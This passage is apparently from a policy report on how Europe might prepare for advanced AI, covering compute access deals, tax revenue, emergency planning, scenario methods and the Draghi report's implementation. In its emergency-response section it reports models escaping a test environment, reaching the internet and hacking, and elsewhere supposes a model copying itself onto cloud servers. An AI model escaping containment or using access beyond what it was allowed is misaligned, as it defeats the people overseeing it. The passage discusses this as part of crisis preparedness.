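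The contract is weakest when a government breaks it rather than the company. If Washington repeated its June order, an American company would have to obey, whatever it had signed. Europe could then cut off the company's datacentres, but this would punish the company for a decision it hadn't made. The threat would work only if the company could persuade Washington to back down, or if Washington badly needed the capacity. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), a survey of the arguments for a large build-out, treats this as an open question. It adds that American companies or their government may refuse to put the best models in European datacentres unless security is very good.

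The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, rejects the whole bargain. She is criticising other proposals to trade European assets for American models, but her objections apply here too. Once a factory has connected an American model to its designs, prices and customer contracts, it can't easily switch, and the supplier can raise its price. Caffarra thinks no long-term contract would prevent this. In her view, European firms made the same mistake when they built businesses on American search engines and app stores and trusted the owners to share the profits fairly. She asks why foreign cloud companies should build essential infrastructure at all, and points to open-weight models as an alternative.

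Her argument is strong for factories but weaker for datacentres. A company that has spent tens of billions of euros on a European site can't move it, so the host country gains bargaining power once the building is finished. That power fades as the chips age, unless the company keeps investing. A report could respond to both points by recommending short contracts with several suppliers and a requirement that public bodies keep a working open-weight model as a backup.

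Even perfect access to AI would bring little benefit to firms that didn't use it, but the strategy doesn't cover adoption, military AI or the distribution of gains. Snabe, the Commission's envoy, instead prioritizes adoption. He urged commissioners to raise productivity with AI rather than chase American and Chinese models, according to *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

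### The 15 per cent compute target

The strategy's target is for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from about 5 per cent. Snabe's blueprint included the same target eleven weeks later. He may not have taken it from the strategy, because The Future Society had already described proposals for 15 per cent in August.

The Future Society estimates that 15 per cent would be over 50 gigawatts. That is roughly 25 times what Europe will have at the end of 2026, and more than twice what the Europe 2031 forecast projects for 2031.

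Schnitzer estimates that Europe needs another 45 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of about €1.3 trillion (trend.at, *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026). That is around €29 billion per gigawatt. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) says the EU's planned gigafactories will cost at least €4–5 billion each, so all seven together would cost about as much as one gigawatt.

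This makes the case for access over building less obvious. The €1.3 trillion is more than the €800 billion for a European frontier project, although the two figures cover different periods. Access is cheaper for Europe only if foreigners pay for most of the datacentres. Schnitzer accepts that European companies can't pay for them alone and wants the EU to attract more foreign investment. CFG recommends special zones with faster permits, which would attract private money without much public spending.

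A target set as a share of the world total usefully rises as other countries build more. But Europe could miss it because the US built more, even if Europe had all the capacity it needed. The target also doesn't distinguish between European-owned and foreign-owned datacentres. Foreign-owned ones might be enough to bargain for access, but military data would probably need European ones. A report would therefore do better to set a minimum amount of European-controlled capacity for essential services, and treat the 15 per cent as a bargaining goal.

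### Emergency response

Preparing for an AI emergency costs far less than building datacentres, and the main choices concern powers and procedures. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets out a detailed plan for the US government. It starts from a view favourable to the industry, arguing that good preparation would protect innovation as well as people. A disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades.

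Governments first have to decide whether to require companies to report incidents or leave reporting voluntary. Voluntary reporting is quick to set up and preserves goodwill, but CNAS expects it to become inadequate as companies have more to lose from openness. It proposes that Congress protect whistleblowers now while officials prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails. Officials might discover that failure only after an accident. Compulsory reporting from the start would avoid this risk, but companies might then report only what the law required.

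CNAS wants one technical body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to lead on AI risks across the government. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate security policy and report regularly to Congress. Officials would write contingency plans so that they could act faster. Alternatively, each agency could stay in charge of its own field. This needs no reorganisation but could cause confusion when one incident affects banks, hospitals and the power grid at once. A report would still have to settle who could order a company to shut down a model, because companies may stop trusting an agency with their secrets if it can also give them orders.

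The remaining proposals are about practice:

- Update the government's cyber incident playbooks with help from AI companies.
- Hold regular exercises with government, companies and non-profit organisations.
- Review each incident afterwards and share the lessons.
- Discuss good practice for handling incidents as they happen with other countries, including adversaries.

Talking to adversaries will be the most controversial of these, since each side could learn the other's weaknesses. But an AI agent that escapes from one country's datacentre can attack computers in another within minutes, and the victim might think the attack was deliberate. CNAS proposes only an exchange of methods. A report could go further and recommend a permanent contact line.

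In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and started hacking. CNAS calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. An exercise based on it would quickly show whether officials in Brussels know whom to call.

The EU AI Office can legally demand information from companies but can't work on national security, while the US has powerful security agencies but relies largely on voluntary disclosure. Europe mostly needs a way to get information from the AI Office to national security services quickly, so copying the CNAS plan would address the wrong problem. The Commission's cybersecurity action plan covers part of this need and includes guidance from ENISA on defending against AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that companies may be slower to release tools that defenders need if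 authorities' procedures for accessing and evaluating models diverge.

### Work and public revenue

The best form of support for displaced workers depends on what jobs remain. Retraining is worth paying for if other occupations are short of staff, but it wastes money if AI takes over the new occupation as well. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone moves to a lower-paid job. It encourages people to return to work quickly and costs little if most of them find jobs. Longer unemployment benefits help even if there are no jobs to move to, but their cost rises just as tax revenue from wages falls.

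Replacing that revenue is difficult. Suppose an employer spends €50,000 a year on a clerk, of which €20,000 goes to the state in income tax and social contributions. An AI system then does the work for €10,000 a year. The employer's profit rises by €40,000, and a 25 per cent tax on the increase brings in €10,000. The state has lost half of its revenue from the job, before paying the clerk any benefits.

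The state would have to tax the saving at 50 per cent to recover the lost revenue from profits. If it instead taxed AI use and let the employer deduct that tax from its taxable profit, it would have to charge about €13,300, more than the price of the AI. A tax that high would discourage employers from using AI at all. People who want to slow job losses might welcome that, but it would also reduce the gains that were supposed to pay for everyone's support.

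Both calculations assume that the employer keeps the saving. If competitors forced it to cut prices, its customers would benefit instead, and the state could collect part of the money through value-added tax (VAT) when they spent it. VAT is harder to avoid by moving profits abroad, but it takes a larger share of income from poorer households. If the clerk found another job at the same wage, the state would lose nothing. A report should therefore estimate who would keep the savings from AI before recommending a tax.

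Some supporters of building datacentres in Europe expect them to help with tax revenue. They argue, according to The Future Society, that countries hosting no AI infrastructure risk losing part of their tax base as income shifts from workers to companies. The sums could be large. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated in *Tomorrow's market today* that a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about $95 on European wholesale markets in 2025. Using it to run a server full of the newest AI chips would bring in about $8,540 at Amazon's list prices.

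But that is revenue, not profit. The owner also has to pay for the chips, and may book much of its profit in another country. Governments may have to offer tax breaks to attract the datacentres. If they compete to offer the largest breaks, they could give away most of the tax revenue they hoped to gain, so a report would need to consider a common limit on these breaks.

### International order

Negele and colleagues list several possible international arrangements for AGI. Four of them differ mainly in who may develop AGI and who can stop the developers.

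| Option | What it could secure | What it could cost Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Market-led development | Fast progress, with no treaty to negotiate | Little say over safety, and access on suppliers' terms |
| A pause once AI passes set risk thresholds | Time to build defences and adapt institutions | Delayed benefits, and danger if a country carries on in secret |
| A single international project | An end to the race between rival projects | Dependence on one organisation that Europe might not control |
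| National projects under a common regulator | Several developers with shared safety rules | Intrusive inspections, and wasted effort if the US or China refuses to join |

In 2025 the Trump administration was closest to the market-led option. Vice President JD Vance warned that too many restrictions could paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Market-led development needs no agreement, so Europe will get it if governments can't agree on another option.

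Trend.at reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call. A spokesperson for Germany's digital minister said that halting AI development in Europe was not viable. The two positions are compatible, because a halt in Europe alone would barely slow the most advanced AI development, whereas an agreement covering the American and Chinese companies could.

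A single project would remove the pressure to cut corners to win, but it would also concentrate an extraordinary amount of power. The Future Society reports the argument that capability held by one or two organisations, however well-intentioned, creates a single point of failure, because nobody else could spot or correct their mistakes. This option is the hardest of the four to negotiate because the US and China would have to merge work they now treat as a source of national strength.

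A common regulator would leave the companies separate, and the UN panel's proposals for certifying safe AGI and possibly creating a UN agency are closer to this option. The regulator would need a way to check what companies told it. According to The Future Society, existing techniques can verify that an answer came from a particular model while adding about 1 per cent to the computation. Inspectors would need a secure facility with tens to a few hundred chips, which even a small country could afford.

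These techniques would help a regulator more than they would help enforce a pause. They can confirm which model is running in a known datacentre, but they can't rule out that someone is training a more dangerous one elsewhere. To verify a pause, governments would also have to track large collections of chips around the world. Europe could help through its position in the chip supply chain, so a report that favoured a pause should treat chip tracking as a priority.

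### Where choices in different fields conflict

The clearest conflict is between using Europe's chip-making machines as leverage and relying on American-designed chips. The strategy calls for an alliance of willing member states to exploit Europe's chokepoints in the AI supply chain, above all ASML's machines, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* also argues that the EU must be willing to use its indispensable assets as leverage. But the 15 per cent target depends on American companies filling European datacentres with those chips.

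If Europe restricted ASML's exports and Washington stopped chip shipments in response, Europe would probably suffer first. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had until they needed parts or repairs, while a half-finished European datacentre would stand empty. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes a similar predicament in that scenario, where the superpowers put pressure on Europe over ASML while the US rations Europe's access to compute.

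Officials working only on trade could reasonably see ASML as Europe's best leverage, and officials working only on datacentres could reasonably assume that chips would keep arriving. Someone responsible for both would have to decide the order of the steps. For example, Europe could first sign access agreements and take delivery of the chips, and agree privately on which American actions would justify export restrictions. The Dutch government would have to take part, since it issues ASML's export licences. An independent strategy can propose this sequence but can't commit governments to it.

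A second conflict is over electricity. Ilan Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, describes a planned German datacentre that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. Kapoor expects datacentres to account for about 10 per cent of the growth in EU electricity demand up to 2030, and to compete for power with housing, industry and the switch away from fossil fuels.

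The 15 per cent target would greatly increase competition for electricity. Running 45 gigawatts of datacentres at full power all year would take about 394 terawatt-hours, roughly a seventh of the electricity the EU now generates. A digital ministry could meet its target while an energy ministry missed its own, and factories that wanted to adopt AI could pay more for power or wait longer for a connection.

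Kapoor wants developers to help pay for new grid capacity and add renewable generation. ECFR's figures suggest that a digital ministry need not worry about these conditions driving investors away. Electricity costs a datacentre owner $95 for every $8,540 its newest chips could earn, or little more than 1 per cent, so even doubling the price would matter less than a long delay. The share would be higher for older chips, or if rental prices fell. Still, Europe could probably charge developers a good deal for a fast connection and use the money to expand the grid for everyone. Subsidising their electricity would give public money to companies that mostly need to connect quickly.

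## How can a report compare options when the course of AI is uncertain?

Whether Europe should build frontier models or secure access to foreign ones depends partly on how AI develops, and nobody can predict that well. A report can check each option against several possible futures, which is called scenario testing. It can also use capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whatever the cause. Or it can set triggers, which postpone a decision until evidence agreed in advance appears.

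### How researchers choose scenarios

A scenario describes one possible course of events. Planners use scenarios to test policies, so a scenario doesn't have to be likely, but it should differ enough from the others to expose a policy's weaknesses.

The British government has produced two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. For the first, in 2023, officials picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Officials removed those that made no sense, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative from the remaining 13. The second set, in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), adds the effect on jobs as a separate uncertainty. The office wants every department to use the scenarios as a shared baseline.

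CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer. One was whether AI had sped up AI research at least threefold, and another was whether the main powers had signed a binding safety agreement. Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. Staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. They ended up with five scenarios:

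- **Plateau:** progress slows, and AI remains useful mainly for narrower tasks.
- **Big AI:** progress continues, but a few companies control the best systems.
- **Arms Race:** the US and China compete for a decisive advantage, and safety comes second.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious accident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to agree on limits.
- **Takeoff:** AI automates its own research and improves very quickly.

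The third set of scenarios comes from a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 people from security agencies, research and industry took part. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. From the 30 combinations they chose five, mostly extreme ones, because governments tend to neglect those. Two of the five scenarios involve superintelligence that people can control. They think this is very unlikely, but some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

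| Pace of AI progress | British government | CFG | CIGI workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows or stops | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Plateau | AI Stall |
| Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Big AI | Precarious Precipice |
| Speeds up sharply | Take-Off | Arms Race, Diplomacy, Takeoff | Hypercompetition, Hyperpower, Rogue ASI |

None of the three groups estimated how likely its scenarios were, but a commission could still favour a policy unintentionally by choosing one set over another. For example, a policy that helped only if progress sped up sharply would pass in one of the five British scenarios, but in three of the five in each of the other two sets, including CFG's.

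The British set also has no scenario in which AI overtakes experts while most firms barely use it, because the Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more widely. It acknowledges that laws, costs or habits could prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly the future that is missing, so a report that relied on these five scenarios alone would leave out one side of a major disagreement.

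CFG left out an arms race in which AI had not yet automated AI research, because its staff thought governments wouldn't make AI a security priority without the rapid gains from such automation. This is open to doubt, since a government might start a huge project in the hope of automating research before its rival did.

Scenarios can also go out of date quickly. In the Plateau storyline of CFG's *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, progress has levelled off by late 2026, whereas METR's study of Anthropic suggests that it has sped up. AI could still reach a plateau, but later than in the storyline. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) included a future called "AI Disappoints", but even in Slow Burn, the slowest of the new British scenarios, progress slows only after 2028 and AI writes nearly all code by 2030. A commission with six months could start from an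 existing set of scenarios, but would have to update them first.

### From scenarios to policies

A robust option is a policy that does acceptably well in every scenario considered. CFG's *AI Preparedness* explains how staff looked for such options:

1. They listed more than forty policies, mostly from CFG's earlier work.
2. Seven staff members separately rated each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty.
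3. They noted the scenarios in which it would be especially useful and those in which it could backfire. If at least three of them saw serious risks in a particular scenario, CFG marked the policy as potentially controversial.
4. They kept twenty that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those that colleagues felt confident about or put in their top ten.

For example, CFG judged that planning for a fall in tax revenue from wages would be critical in Takeoff, important in Big AI and Arms Race, useful in Diplomacy and less urgent in Plateau. Planning is robust because it costs little even if AI replaces few workers. A new tax on AI would be much less robust, since in Plateau it could discourage firms from using AI even though revenue from wages had not fallen.

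The scores depend on the judgement of seven colleagues, who tested policies largely from their own organisation against scenarios it had also written. CFG says the scores are indicative rather than precise. A commission could get more independent scores by asking finance ministries, companies and trade unions to rate the same policies, and it could publish where they disagreed.

Another problem is that CFG rates policies one at a time, although some depend on others. A joint European AI laboratory, for instance, would need the compute that special datacentre zones are meant to provide. CFG therefore warns governments not to pick and choose, but acknowledges that its method doesn't capture these links. If Europe carried out only half the list, the ratings would give little indication of how well that half would work.

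Robust options can also be mild. CFG gave lower priority to policies that suit only one scenario or face strong political opposition. This kind of filter tends to remove measures that would be vital in one future and pointless in the rest, such as an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. CFG's final list still includes some ambitious policies, such as the joint laboratory and a single European capital market.

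Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting AI incidents, would help in most or all scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as an emergency shutdown plan for a superintelligence that nobody can control, might be essential in one scenario. Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to carry out both now, because AI could advance suddenly and the cost is modest compared with what is at stake.

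This works for cheap measures, but some measures conflict. The recommendation for AI Stall is to remove regulatory obstacles so that firms adopt AI faster. For Precarious Precipice, in which AI stops just short of AGI, the recommendation is to set international limits on how far society automates, if needed. A government can't fully prepare for both, so it has to decide which future worries it more.

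They also argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That is a convincing argument for making a plan, which might cost a few million euros. It doesn't settle whether to spend €100 billion on infrastructure, which could be a bad investment if the chance is 5 per cent and a good one if it is 50 per cent.

### Comparing options by regret

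Planners can use regret to compare expensive options without estimating probabilities. The regret of an option is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same scenario. The usual rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest.

The table applies this to three options for access to frontier AI. The scores are invented, and higher is better. Regret is in brackets.

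| Option | Plateau | Takeoff | Arms Race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | −4 (7) | 5 (2) | 7 (0) | 7 |
| Secure access | 2 (1) | 7 (0) | 1 (6) | 6 |
| Wait | 3 (0) | −8 (15) | −6 (13) | 15 |

In Plateau, waiting scores highest, at 3. Building scores −4 because Europe has paid for models it didn't need, so its regret is 7. In Arms Race, building scores highest, at 7. Access scores only 1 because foreign governments may cut it off, so its regret is 6. Waiting does worst in Takeoff, where it scores −8 and access scores 7, so its regret is 15. The rule favours access because its largest regret, 6, is lower than the other options'.

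Now suppose a minister thinks Arms Race has a 60 per cent chance and the other two scenarios have 20 per cent each. The average score is 0.2 × −4 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.4 for building and 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.4 for access. The minister should therefore prefer building, even though the scores have not changed.

Neither calculation is wrong. The regret rule ignores likelihood, so a scenario with a 1 per cent chance can decide the result. Averages include likelihood, but they need probabilities, and forecasters disagree about those. The regret rule leaves that disagreement unresolved and keeps probabilities out of the choice. A minister who is fairly confident that an arms race is coming has no good reason to leave them out.

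A report can still reduce the disagreement. If Plateau and Takeoff are equally likely, building is better than access whenever the chance of Arms Race is above 40 per cent. Ministers would then only have to agree on whether the chance is above 40 per cent, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

The regret rule is also sensitive to what goes into the table:

- **Scenarios.** If the researchers had left out Plateau, the largest regret from building would be only 2, and the rule would favour building.
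- **Scores.** If access scored −1 in Arms Race instead of 1, its regret there would be 8, and building would win again.
- **Options.** If the researchers removed waiting, building and access would tie at 6, although waiting was never a serious contender.

A lead of one point is therefore weak evidence for access. A report should publish the whole table and show which changes would reverse the result, so that a ministry can't get the answer it wants by adding a hopeless option.

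### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Scenario testing compares policies, but in an emergency a government also needs people with the skills and legal powers to respond. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, adapted a method from defence and homeland security to identify the abilities a government would need. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and the law would have to let that agency order the cloud company to shut the model down. The government would need these abilities whichever company had built the model. By contrast, preparations for one event may fail when a different one happens, as Britain's plans for pandemic influenza did when Covid-19 arrived.

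The method has four steps:

1. **Collect varied scenarios.** The researchers covered loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each threat they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit every combination. This gave just under 30.
2. **List the capabilities.** Each one pairs an action with a target. For instance, "contain" and "deployment" together mean the ability to cut off a model that people are already using. There were 65 in all.
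3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters first decide whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly and has no severe side effects. Another might count only those in which it changes the outcome of the crisis.

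The first step addresses a mistake that US homeland security planners made in the 2000s. Of the 15 scenarios they used, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they produced.

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if a larger study confirms this, governments could start with coordination before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

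All but one of the rules count a capability if it is at least partly effective, which may partly explain why their rankings are similar. The exception counts only capabilities that change the outcome, and its ranking is quite different. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model came top with 32 per cent. A government that cares most about stopping a disaster might therefore have different priorities from one that wants to be useful in as many crises as possible.

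The findings on preparation are more useful. The raters thought a government could usually improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but only 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The last two gaps are probably smaller because countries already have health agencies and cyber defence centres. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also reports that RAND's AGI research commonly finds that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it begins.

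Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If that is right, a government could pay for 11 of those 12 and still be unable to respond, so spreading a small budget evenly could be a poor choice. None of the 13 was essential in a scenario about winning a race to AGI. The list may have been missing a useful capability, or an emergency response may not be able to solve that problem.

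All these results are tentative. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, and could only make an informed guess about the effectiveness of those no government has tried. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, even with one rater. The researchers weighted all scenarios equally, which they acknowledge isn't neutral, because the results then depend on the mix of scenarios.

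A preparedness report could use the method for its chapter on emergencies, but not to decide how to replace income tax or how many datacentres to build. Britain already has a suitable process, since it reviewed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026. The researchers also recommend two cheap steps that could come first: choosing a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and checking whether governments already have working contacts with the companies and foreign regulators they would need.

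### Decisions agreed in advance

Capability-based planning identifies what a government should have ready, but not when it should act. To address timing, a report could recommend triggers, which are measurements that set off a response agreed in advance. Leading AI companies have adopted a version of this called if-then commitments, in which a company promises to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Nobody has to predict when that will happen, and people can debate the response before a crisis.

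A reliable measure of AI progress is hard to find. One candidate is METR's measure of the longest software task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. According to the Government Office for Science, the task length at which models succeed about half the time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At that pace, it would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, in early 2027.

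But a government might reasonably want AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time before it acted. By that standard, METR's figure was about three hours in May 2026, and at the same pace it wouldn't reach a working month until late 2027. Two governments with the same "month-long task" trigger could therefore act roughly nine months apart if they required different success rates. METR's figure is also based on well-defined software work and is a poor guide to messier jobs, so it would be a better trigger for cybersecurity measures than for unemployment support.

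CFG gave its scenario factors measurable definitions, which could serve as triggers although CFG didn't write them for that purpose. Each has its own weakness:

- **AI speeds up AI research at least threefold.** Companies hold most of the evidence, and METR's estimate of a related speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with its assumptions.
- **AI raises US unemployment by at least 5 percentage points.** Like other labour market triggers, this one would go off late, and officials might mistake a recession for automation.
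- **Both the US and China launch huge projects to win an AI race.** CFG's examples include investments of more than $10 billion. Public budgets are fairly easy to check, but a government could hide a military project or describe it as ordinary research.

A test can also become too easy to be a useful trigger. CFG tracked automated AI research with RE-Bench, a set of research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. CFG expects scores to stop being informative at around 1.7. A trigger set close to that limit might never go off, even if AI kept improving.

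Even a good measure doesn't guarantee action. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies set different thresholds and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Companies can also change their commitments. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable steps. A government could weaken its own triggers in the same way if acting on them became expensive.

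Participants in the CIGI workshop called for international monitoring with "concrete metrics and response triggers", but the published summary doesn't name any metrics. A report would have to name them and specify who measures them and who must act on the results. A sensible design would use several metrics together and have an independent body report the results. For drastic steps, a trigger could require ministers to decide publicly within two weeks instead of starting the policy automatically. That would limit the damage from a false alarm and still make a real warning harder to ignore.

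The invented table shows why this work could be worthwhile. Suppose Europe secures access now and prepares sites and staff so it can start building if there are clear signs of an arms race. The preparation lowers the plan's score by one point in Plateau and Takeoff, to 1 and 6. In Arms Race, the plan scores 5, two points less than building at once, because construction starts later. Its largest regret is only 2. If Plateau and Takeoff are equally likely, it also has the best average score whenever the chance of Arms Race is between 20 and 60 per cent, so people who disagree quite strongly about that chance could support the same plan.

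This depends on the trigger working. If Europe missed the signs of an arms race, it would have paid for the preparation and still have only foreign access. The plan would then score 0 in Arms Race, with a regret of 7, equal to the worst regret from building at home.

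## What did the European Union do with the Draghi and Niinistö reports?

Two recent European reports, both similar to the one that Negele and colleagues propose, show what can happen after a preparedness report is published. Mario Draghi wrote about competitiveness, and Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, wrote about preparing for crises and war. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen requested both reports. They were published in the second half of 2024, so the EU has had about two years to respond.

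### How the Draghi report came about

Von der Leyen announced the Draghi report in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. Malay Mail (2023) quoted her as saying that Europe would do "whatever it takes" to stay competitive, an echo of Draghi's 2012 promise to save the euro. In *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen* (2025), she recalled that when she called Draghi, he set one condition, that the report had to make a real difference, and that he didn't want to write another academic paper. He and his small team worked on it for a year, and he and von der Leyen presented it on 9 September 2024.

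The report runs to about 400 pages and warns that Europe faces a "slow agony" if it keeps falling behind the United States and China. Institut Montaigne's *Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026), a study by a Paris think tank, groups its demands under five themes:

- **Innovation:** a company status valid across the whole EU, and a research agency that funds risky projects, modelled on the American ARPA agencies.
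- **Energy and climate:** cheaper energy, and one plan for both cutting emissions and keeping industry competitive.
- **Security:** less dependence on foreign suppliers, coordinated defence spending, and a preference for European products when governments buy.
- **Investment:** an extra €750–800 billion a year, a single capital market and more common borrowing.
- **Governance:** fewer national vetoes, and more freedom for groups of countries to go ahead without the rest.

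In May 2026 Draghi raised his estimate of the investment needed to nearly €1.2 trillion a year, including recent defence commitments, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). EPRS adds that the vulnerabilities he identified remain largely unresolved.

### What moved and what stalled

The Commission moved fastest on documents it could write itself. In January 2025 it published the Competitiveness Compass, which turned the Draghi report into a list of planned policies. It followed this with a Clean Industrial Deal, action plans for cars, steel and chemicals, and the AI gigafactory programme. By September 2025 it had also presented six packages to simplify EU rules, which von der Leyen said would save companies €8 billion a year. But the packages needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, and she complained that they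 had already waited a long time.

Institut Montaigne found the same pattern across the whole report. Two-thirds of the progress it measured up to May 2026 came from steps that the Commission can take alone, such as new rules on state aid or a non-binding strategy. The EU had fully carried out only 3 per cent of the more substantial reforms, mostly in defence. Measures that would move power from national governments to the EU had made no progress.

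| Demand | Who has to agree | Progress by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merger rules that give more weight to innovation | The Commission | Draft published in April 2026 |
| EU-wide company status | Parliament and Council | Proposed in March 2026, without labour law or tax |
| Single capital market | Parliament and Council | Several laws under negotiation |
| Common borrowing for joint investment | All member states | Stalled |
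| Majority votes in place of vetoes | All member states | None |

Common borrowing stalled because governments disagree about who would pay. France, Italy, Spain and Poland want it, while Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and the Nordic countries oppose it. EU governments haven't even settled how to repay what the EU borrowed for its recovery from Covid-19. Moving from unanimity to majority voting is harder still, because every government would have to agree and most of the smaller ones don't want to. Smaller states also resisted the proposed research agency, because it might send most of its money to a few countries if it backed only the best projects.

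Proposals can also shrink before anyone votes on them. Draghi wanted the new company status to cover insolvency and parts of labour law and tax. In a speech published by Groupe d'études géopolitiques as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he predicted that the first step would probably be only a digital business identity, because member states' support was uncertain. The Commission's proposal went somewhat further but left out labour law and tax, where governments guard their powers most closely.

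The Commission's power to act alone doesn't fully explain which measures moved quickly. The Commission writes merger guidelines itself, yet they were still pending a year after the report, and executives were delaying investments until they came out, according to The Irish Times' *EU economy falls behind global rivals due to ‘complacency’, warns Mario Draghi* (2025). The Commission also had not acted on almost half of the innovation measures that were largely within its remit. The EU moved faster on defence, even though national governments control most of it. It approved SAFE, a €150 billion loan programme for joint defence purchases, in 72 days.

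In *The Draghi report, two years on*, the Bank of Spain economist Díez Catalán (2026) argues that shared urgency explains progress better than cost or political feasibility. In December 2024, analysts at the Elcano institute in Madrid rated defence the hardest area to reform. But the share of defence measures at least partly in place rose from 22 per cent in September 2025 to 53 per cent in July 2026, as European governments came to doubt that the Trump administration would defend them. Cost limited progress less than might be expected, since 53 per cent of Draghi's proposals need no new public investment.

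Energy does not fit this theory well. A war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices in 2026, and Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026) describes energy costs as one of Europe's main problems. Yet the EU had fully carried out only one of 83 energy measures by July. Governments were all under pressure but wanted different measures, because each has its own mix of gas, nuclear and renewable power and a treaty right to choose it. Urgency probably helps most when governments also agree on what to do.

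The recommendations of a report on AGI would divide in the same way. The Commission could hire more model testers by itself, but a new EU tax would need the approval of all 27 member governments, which might not feel urgency until revenue from taxes on wages had already fallen.

### Why the counts of implementation differ

A report's implementation rate is the share of its recommendations that have been carried out, by a stated way of counting. The best-known rate for the Draghi report comes from the Draghi Observatory, run by the European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank. It found that the EU had fully implemented 43 of 383 recommendations (11.2 per cent) after one year. Another 20.1 per cent were partially implemented, 46 per cent were in progress and 22.7 per cent were not implemented (Eunews, 2025).

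Nine months later, Institut Montaigne published a rate of 30 per cent. Its researchers split the report into 567 recommendations, made up of 177 general aims and 390 detailed instructions, and calculated the rate from the detailed instructions only. They weighted each instruction from 1 to 5 by the difficulty of the legal procedure, so a treaty change counts for more than a Commission strategy paper. They also gave partial credit, including for Commission proposals that had not yet become law.

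Of the 30 percentage points, 12 come from fully implemented measures, 10 from partially implemented ones and 8 from proposed laws, which could still fail or be weakened.

| Count | Recommendations | Fully implemented | Fully or partly implemented | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draghi Observatory, September 2025 | 383 | 11.2% | 31.3% | 11.2% |
| Institut Montaigne, May 2026 | 390 | 18% | 41% | 30% |
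| Draghi Observatory, July 2026 | 383 | 15.7% | 41.3% | 15.7% |

The two organisations agree much more closely than their headlines suggest. By mid-2026, both found that the EU had at least partly implemented about 41 per cent of the recommendations. If the Observatory gave half a mark for partial implementation, its July rate would be 28.5 per cent, close to Institut Montaigne's 30. Most of the apparent gap comes from differences in how they score partial implementation and from the eight months between the first two counts.

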